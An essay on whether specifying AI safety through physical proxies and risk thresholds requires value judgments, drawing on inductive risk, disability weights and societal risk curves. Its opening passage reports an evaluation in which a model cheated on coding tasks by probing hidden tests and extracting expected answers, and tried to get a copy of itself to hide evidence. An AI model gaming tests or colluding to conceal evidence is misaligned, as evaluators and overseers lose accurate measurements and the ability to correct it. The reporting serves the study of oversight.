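In June 2026, cheating made one of METR's own measurements unusable. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. The model hid exploits in preliminary submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and in another task it extracted hidden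 code containing the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest, although the model's behaviour was the same. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considered none of the figures a robust measurement. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, but cautioned that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not lead it to change its conclusions.

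None of these tests included a verifier, so their cheating rates do not predict how often a proven physical limit would fail. Cheating may also be unusually easy in software, where the model and the code that scores it often run on the same computer. A river gauge is harder to reach, but a system that manages a power grid may well have access to the software that collects its readings, and the METR results suggest that careful designers can overlook such access.

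METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, which it took as a sign that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR could become more worried if future models showed far less misbehaviour, since those models might have learned to hide it. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR says an ordinary pre-release test cannot rule out this kind of evasion, because checking for it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

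## Whether choosing the proxies is already a value judgment

Even an AI system that never cheated would only stay within limits that somebody had chosen. Physical proxies appeal partly because people can check a force or a voltage without first agreeing about ethics. But people may still need that agreement earlier, when they decide what to measure and how much of it to allow. NIOSH, for example, chose its noise limit knowing that some workers would still lose their hearing.

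### Five choices

Anyone who builds a specification from physical proxies has to decide:

1. which quantities count
2. where the thresholds lie
3. how to combine harms to different people
4. whose bodies, and which other beings, the limits protect
5. how much useful activity the limits may forbid for the sake of safety

The argument that such a specification contains value judgments rests on two claims about this list. The first is that facts alone settle none of the choices on it. The second is that a choice is a value judgment if facts leave it open and it affects how well people fare.

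The choice of quantities looks the most factual, though it depends on a value judgment about which harms to count. People have to decide that deafness belongs on the list and boredom does not, because research cannot settle that. Once they agree that nobody should go deaf, research can show that sound pressure matters and the colour of the headphones does not.

Some thresholds seem to come from nature or engineering. For example, a generator disconnects at a particular voltage regardless of anyone's values. This makes choosing a limit easier, but someone still has to decide how far below that voltage to stay and how often the grid may exceed it. When damage rises smoothly with the dose, as it seems to with fine particles, there is no natural threshold to use as a limit.

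Combining harms is even harder, because no measurement shows whether to limit expected deaths or the risk to any one person. Suppose one plan gives a single person a 1% chance of dying, and another gives each of 1,000 people a 0.001% chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 in both cases, so a limit on expected deaths treats the plans alike. A limit on the risk to any one person may allow the second plan and forbid the first.

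Health economists face the same problem when they add up years of healthy life. The usual method values each year equally, whoever gains it. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, call this a value judgment and describe newer methods that give extra weight to people who are severely ill.

Dalrymple agreed in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* that the boundaries he wanted to protect were mainly those of humans, but to some degree also those of plants and animals, and perhaps nations and institutions. A specification would have to turn "to some degree" into a rule. Designers of a robot lawnmower, for example, must decide whether it should stop for a hedgehog as well as for a child's hand. Biologists can tell them a lot about whether hedgehogs feel pain, but not how much mowing speed to give up to protect them.

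Facts do more for the last choice, how much useful activity to forbid. Suppose a company that makes DNA to order can screen its orders in three ways:

| Screening rule | Dangerous orders missed | Useful orders refused |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | 12% |
| C | 1 in 100,000 | 12% |

Rule B is a mistake on any reasonable view, because A is just as safe and refuses fewer orders, while C is safer and refuses no more. Choosing between A and C means deciding how many refused orders, some of them for medical research, are acceptable to stop one dangerous order.

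Facts therefore settle none of the choices, but they can rule out many of the options. The remaining decisions are value judgments, but people can give better or worse reasons for them.

### Inductive risk

In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner made a similar argument about science in general. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, it is reasonable to demand much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

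Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis, or rejecting a true one, inductive risk. A simple calculation shows how it enters a safety threshold. Suppose a verifier can approve or block a plan that has a probability p of being harmful. Let L be the cost of approving a harmful plan and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Approval has the lower expected cost when:

p < B / (B + L)

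If a wrong approval is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, the verifier should approve plans with less than a 10% chance of harm. If it is 999 times as bad, the limit is 0.1%. So someone who writes 0.1% into a specification has in effect chosen a number for how much worse a wrong approval is than a wrong refusal, perhaps without noticing.

Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that such judgments also enter much earlier in research. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Counting doubtful slides as tumours tends to overstate the danger, and leaving them out tends to understate it. The result that reaches a regulator therefore already reflects some balance between the two errors.

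A world model can also contain value judgments. When engineers are unsure how hard a car in front might brake, assuming a high figure makes collisions less likely, while assuming a low one keeps traffic moving. The number appears as a physical parameter, so a reviewer looking for value judgments might check only the specification and miss this one.

### Reporting probabilities and leaving the decision to others

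Richard Jeffrey gave the best-known reply to Rudner in 1956. He argued that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and let other people decide what to do about it. The same hypothesis may matter to many decisions with different stakes, so no single level of confidence would suit all of them.

Rudner had anticipated this, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3%. Douglas's pathologists illustrate this, since they would have had to classify the slides before anyone could calculate a probability. Still, Jeffrey's advice works fairly well for someone writing a report, because the reader can look at the figure and the assumptions behind it before deciding.

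A verifier has to either allow or block an action, so the threshold must be in the formula before the system proposes anything. The earlier specification for noise required the probability of reaching the daily limit to be at most 1%. An engineer who refused to choose between 1% and 0.1% would have no specification to prove. The chosen threshold also applies to thousands of later actions that nobody will review individually, even though their stakes may vary.

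Engineers can keep part of Jeffrey's division of labour if someone else chooses the threshold in advance. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose certifying AI systems in two stages. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of conditions it covers. Engineers then test statistically whether the system's failure rate is below δ. Levy and Perl say that engineering alone cannot determine either the rate or the range. They compare δ with a speed limit, which reflects how many crashes a society tolerates for the sake of getting around.

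This arrangement is sensible and makes the value judgment public. Jeffrey's reply changes who makes that judgment, but the judgment remains in the specification and the certificate.

The two stages are also harder to separate than they look. In their worked example, an automatic emergency brake for cars, Levy and Perl take δ from aviation, where a critical system may fail at most once in a billion hours. Regulators chose that figure for aircraft, and pedestrians might want a different one. It is also difficult to test. Levy and Perl rely on a statistical result called Hoeffding's inequality. Even if the brake never failed a test, being 99% confident that its failure rate per test is below δ would take about this many independent tests:

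n = ln(100) / (2δ²)

For a δ of one in a thousand, that is 2.3 million tests. For one in a billion, it is 2.3 billion billion, which would take about 73,000 years at a million tests a second. A sharper method that counts failures would need about 4.6 billion tests for the same δ, provided that the brake passed every one. With either method, an authority choosing δ would have to ask how many tests engineers can feasibly run, and the answer would influence how much risk it accepted.

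Choosing the range of test conditions raises a similar difficulty. A brake might pass easily if the tests include glare and a scratched lens but leave out snow. Levy and Perl acknowledge that a badly chosen range could produce a certificate that does not ensure safety in use.

### How bad it is to be blind

The Global Burden of Disease study, a long-running project that estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury, shows how much can depend on a choice of this kind. It combines deaths and illness in one unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. For a single year, the calculation is roughly:

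DALYs = years lost to early death + (number of people with each condition × its disability weight)

A disability weight of 0 means full health, and a weight of 1 means a loss of health as great as death. If the weight for a condition is 0.2, five people who live with it for a year together account for one DALY.

For the edition published in 1996, a small group of health professionals set the weights, partly by using the person trade-off, a method in which they judged how many people helped in one way were worth a given number helped in another. *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) replaced these weights with the results of public surveys. The surveys included interviews with 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and online responses from another 16,328 people from 167 countries.

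Most of the questions described two imaginary people with different conditions and asked which was healthier. Statisticians can turn many such answers into a scale, because two conditions are probably close together if people often disagree about which is worse. Some online participants also compared programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent disease, which let the researchers place the conditions between 0 and 1.

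The weight for infertility fell from 0.18 to 0.01. The weight for blindness fell from 0.60 to 0.195, while the weight for acute low back pain rose from 0.06 to 0.27, so a month of acute low back pain now counted as a greater loss of health than a month of blindness.

One likely reason is the change in the question's wording. According to *The Peter Watson Memorial Lecture “Vision for the World”*, earlier surveys had asked who was "more disabled", and many people answered the new question by saying that blind people are perfectly healthy but cannot see. The World Health Organization later settled on a weight of 0.338. Salomon and colleagues say only that the fall could partly reflect their decision to measure health instead of overall welfare. They had also changed who answered the questions and how the questions described each condition, so nobody can attribute the whole fall to one change.

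*The Lancet Global Health Commission on Global Eye Health* estimates that 43.3 million people were blind in 2020. Multiplying that number by each weight gives very different totals:

| Weight for blindness | Origin | Healthy years lost in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | Health professionals | 26.0 million |
| 0.338 | World Health Organization's revision | 14.6 million |
| 0.195 | Public surveys | 8.4 million |

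*The economic impact of sight loss and blindness in the UK* attributes 219,106 DALYs to sight loss in 2013 using the disability weights from 2004, but only 81,033 using the 2010 weights. The study valued each DALY at £88,825, so the change in weights alone would reduce the estimated cost of lost well-being from £19.5 billion to about £7.2 billion.

The order of priorities can change too. *Estimating the effectiveness of a hospital's interventions in India* lists both the old and new weights for its patients' conditions. The weight for severe diarrhoea is 0.119 in the old set and 0.281 in the new one. A year of blindness from cataract was about five times as bad as a year of severe diarrhoea under the old weights, but less bad under the new ones.

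Such a weight could determine whether a verifier approves a machine. Suppose a specification allows each worker an expected loss of at most 0.005 healthy years in the first year, and a machine has a 1% chance of blinding its operator at the start of that year. If blindness has a weight of 0.6, the expected loss is 0.006 years and the machine fails. If the weight is 0.195, the expected loss is about 0.002 years and the machine passes, even though the physics and the proof are the same.

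The old and new weights partly measure different things, so the new one is not simply a correction of the old, even though its survey was much larger. The low weight may be about right if harm means a loss of health, but the higher one may be closer if harm means a worse life, or more difficulty in getting around and finding work. Even a perfect survey would not show which of these a safety specification should limit.

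Researchers also have to choose whose opinion to ask. Health professionals know many conditions, but when rating one they may think of the other illnesses that usually accompany it. Blind people know most about blindness, but they may have adapted to it and so rate it as milder than others would. One could treat that adaptation as a distortion, or as evidence that blindness is less bad than sighted people imagine. The usual argument for asking the general public is democratic, since the results guide public policy.

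Even the way a condition is described can greatly change its weight. A later round of the study made social isolation more explicit in its description of deafness, and one of the weights for deafness rose from 0.09 to 0.32.

Salomon and colleagues found that each survey's results correlated with the pooled results at 0.9 or above, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. This much agreement counts against the view that such judgments are merely cultural. But the household surveys left out the questions comparing illness with death, so Salomon and colleagues could not say whether people in different countries would trade one against the other at the same rate. A specification needs such a rate to add deaths and injuries together.

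### How much risk is tolerable

Deciding how bad each outcome is still leaves open how often it may happen. The formal definition of a guaranteed-safe system in the position paper requires the specification to encode "societal risk criteria", which people should ideally set by collective deliberation. Dalrymple and colleagues mention one form these could take, a societal risk curve. It sets how often accidents of each size may happen. If F(N) is the number of accidents per year that kill at least N people, a common version is:

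F(N) ≤ k / Nᵃ

The constant k sets the overall strictness, and the exponent a sets how much stricter the limit becomes for larger accidents.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published one point on such a curve in 2001. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the accident is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Extending the curve from that point requires a choice of exponent:

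| Deaths in one accident | Limit with a = 1 | Limit with a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | once in 500 years | once in 50 years |
| 50 or more | once in 5,000 years | once in 5,000 years |
| 500 or more | once in 50,000 years | once in 500,000 years |

With an exponent of 1, an accident ten times as large has to be ten times as rare. With an exponent of 2, it has to be a hundred times as rare, which makes sense if one disaster that kills 500 people is worse than ten that kill 50 each. Some people think it is, because a large disaster can destroy a whole community. Others think every death should count the same. Dutch guidelines for hazardous plants have used an exponent of 2.

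The curve gives little guidance about human extinction. For eight billion deaths, an exponent of 1 allows about one extinction in 800 billion years, and an exponent of 2 makes the limit more than 100 million times stricter. Nobody could verify either figure. Neither includes the people who would never be born, so whoever writes a specification would also have to decide whether it protects future generations.

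British regulators use two limits for the risk to a single person. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, British law generally expects operators to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. A verifier could check the two limits fairly easily, but to check whether an operator between them has reduced the risk enough, it would also need a price for added safety.

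The HSE's upper limit for workers in general is 1 in 1,000 per year, ten times as high as for members of the public. The usual justification is that workers are paid for the risk and have some choice about taking it, unlike people who live near a plant. This is a moral reason, not a claim that workers can physically withstand more. It is reasonable, but a worker with few other job options might dispute it.

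Limits set for each plant or system can add up, as pollution allowances do when factories share a city's air. If a rule allows each AI system a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a fatal accident in a year, ten thousand such systems would cause about one a year. Someone has to decide whether the limit applies to one system, one company or the whole country.

One way to make these choices more factual would be to find out how much risk people already accept. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, tried this in 1969 and concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) revisits his work to ask "How safe is safe enough?" of AI. It distinguishes a society's risk tolerance, the risk people will bear, from a risk threshold, the level beyond which someone has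 to act. It also describes risk analysis as partly scientific and partly a matter of public policy.

Data about behaviour are useful here but do not settle the question. People may accept a risk because they do not know about it or cannot afford to avoid it. Basing a specification on what people accept today is itself a judgment about whose preferences should count.

### Whether preventing harm requires fewer value judgments

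All this shows that a specification contains value judgments, but not how many of them people have to agree on. Supporters of physical limits can argue that preventing harm requires much less agreement than doing good. Three friends may never agree on the best restaurant in town, but if one is allergic to peanuts and another eats no meat, they can quickly rule out the places where one of them couldn't eat.

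A sufficient condition works in the same way. Let Bᵢ be the set of outcomes that person i finds intolerable. A cautious specification can forbid them all:

forbidden = B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ … ∪ Bₙ

Nobody has to rank the remaining outcomes or accept anyone else's reasons. People with different tastes in music can accept the same noise limit, even if one would have chosen 78 decibels and another 82. The agreement that Salomon and colleagues found is some evidence for this view, though they did not test whether people agree less about what makes a life go well.

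The approach allows fewer plans as more people add to the list. If each group independently rules out 5% of possible plans, ten groups leave 60% of them, 50 groups leave 8%, and 100 groups leave 0.6%. In reality the lists overlap, since nearly everyone wants to forbid poisoning the water supply. Where they do not overlap, someone has to decide which objections are serious enough to count.

Wide margins can also rule out things that people value. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a specification for a household robot that helps people who need support. It should bring them things and move around safely, "ensuring no harm comes to humans". If a man with weak hands asks for tea, there is always some chance that he will spill it and scald himself. A robot that followed the rule literally would never bring him hot tea, and perhaps never help him out of bed, even though he might well prefer to take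 the risk.

Whether a missing cup of tea is a harm, which the specification covers, or only a missing benefit, which it doesn't, depends on the default. If the robot has replaced a carer who brought him tea every morning, he is worse off than before. The distinction between harm and benefit was supposed to reduce the need for value judgments, but choosing the default requires one.

Limits can also conflict. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook", which ranks the rules to determine which the car should break when it cannot obey them all. "Do not hit a person" would rank above "stay in your lane". The ranking does not have to be complete. Engineers might leave "protect the passenger" and "protect the cyclist" unranked because they cannot agree. Plans that favour either one would then satisfy the rulebook. Without a value judgment about whom to protect, the planning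 software would choose between those plans by an unrelated criterion, perhaps the shorter journey.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, gives a different reason to think that safety needs fewer values. Her 2023 paper separates the safety of an AI system from value alignment, the task of making a system act on human values and intentions. Dalrymple and colleagues cite her work for this distinction and for the point that an appropriate specification depends on where and how people use the system.

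A crane can do exactly what its operator intends and still drop a load on a passer-by. It can also be safe without representing anybody's values, as long as its loads never pass over people. An engineer who fences off the area under the crane needs to know about loads, cables and where people walk, but not what makes the operator's life worthwhile.

Khlaaf's distinction is right, and it means physical limits can be useful before anyone has solved ethics. The engineer still has to make value judgments when setting them, such as what chance of a dropped load is acceptable and whether the fence may block a public path. The distinction also fits narrow systems better than general ones. It is clear where a crane can cause harm, but a general-purpose assistant gives advice about health, money and relationships, and people disagree about what would count as harm in many of those conversations.

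Preventing harm seems to need less agreement about values than doing good, at least for severe injuries that nearly everyone wants to avoid. The advantage shrinks as a specification covers milder harms, more kinds of activity and more people.

### Who has been asked

Developers have so far made most of these decisions for advanced AI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 27 countries and the European Union also announced at the summit that they would define thresholds. The OECD and others have since asked for public comments. Companies have published safety frameworks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes growing support for an international campaign for "red lines" that AI must not cross.

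Most of the companies' thresholds concern what a model can do, such as how much it could help someone make a weapon. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that these capabilities are proxies for risk, and that the thresholds do not directly state how likely or severe a harm would be. To set the thresholds, someone had to decide how much capability was too much.

There is little sign that companies have asked the public how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 34% for turning its risk tolerance into specific thresholds, but 0% for how the developer had set that tolerance. The reviewers found no evidence that the developer had consulted the public or regulators about acceptable risk. A developer can therefore have fairly precise thresholds without being able to show that anyone outside the company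 agreed to them.

One possible remedy is a citizens' assembly, in which members of the public hear from experts and discuss a subject at length. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept, because these judgments require time and reflection rather than the diagnosis of an urgent technical fault. The essay's example is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which turned a long-term emissions target into specific policies.

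Recent assemblies on AI have discussed broader questions. EPFL (2025), the Swiss technical university, reported on an assembly whose participants chose five main issues and set two objectives for each. In the spring of 2026, 99 people took part in a day-long event in Edinburgh, and its recommendations concern skills, national infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight (University of Edinburgh, *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*). But a verifier needs a specific limit, such as 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, and few people have a considered opinion about which it should be.

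The method used in the surveys on blindness could turn people's opinions into a number. In the Bangladesh sample, 43% of participants had no schooling, yet they could say which of two people was healthier, and statisticians derived the weights from many such answers. An assembly could compare pairs of accidents, or an accident with the loss of a useful service. The organisers would need to test several wordings first, because asking which accident is "worse" might produce a different limit from asking which is "less acceptable".
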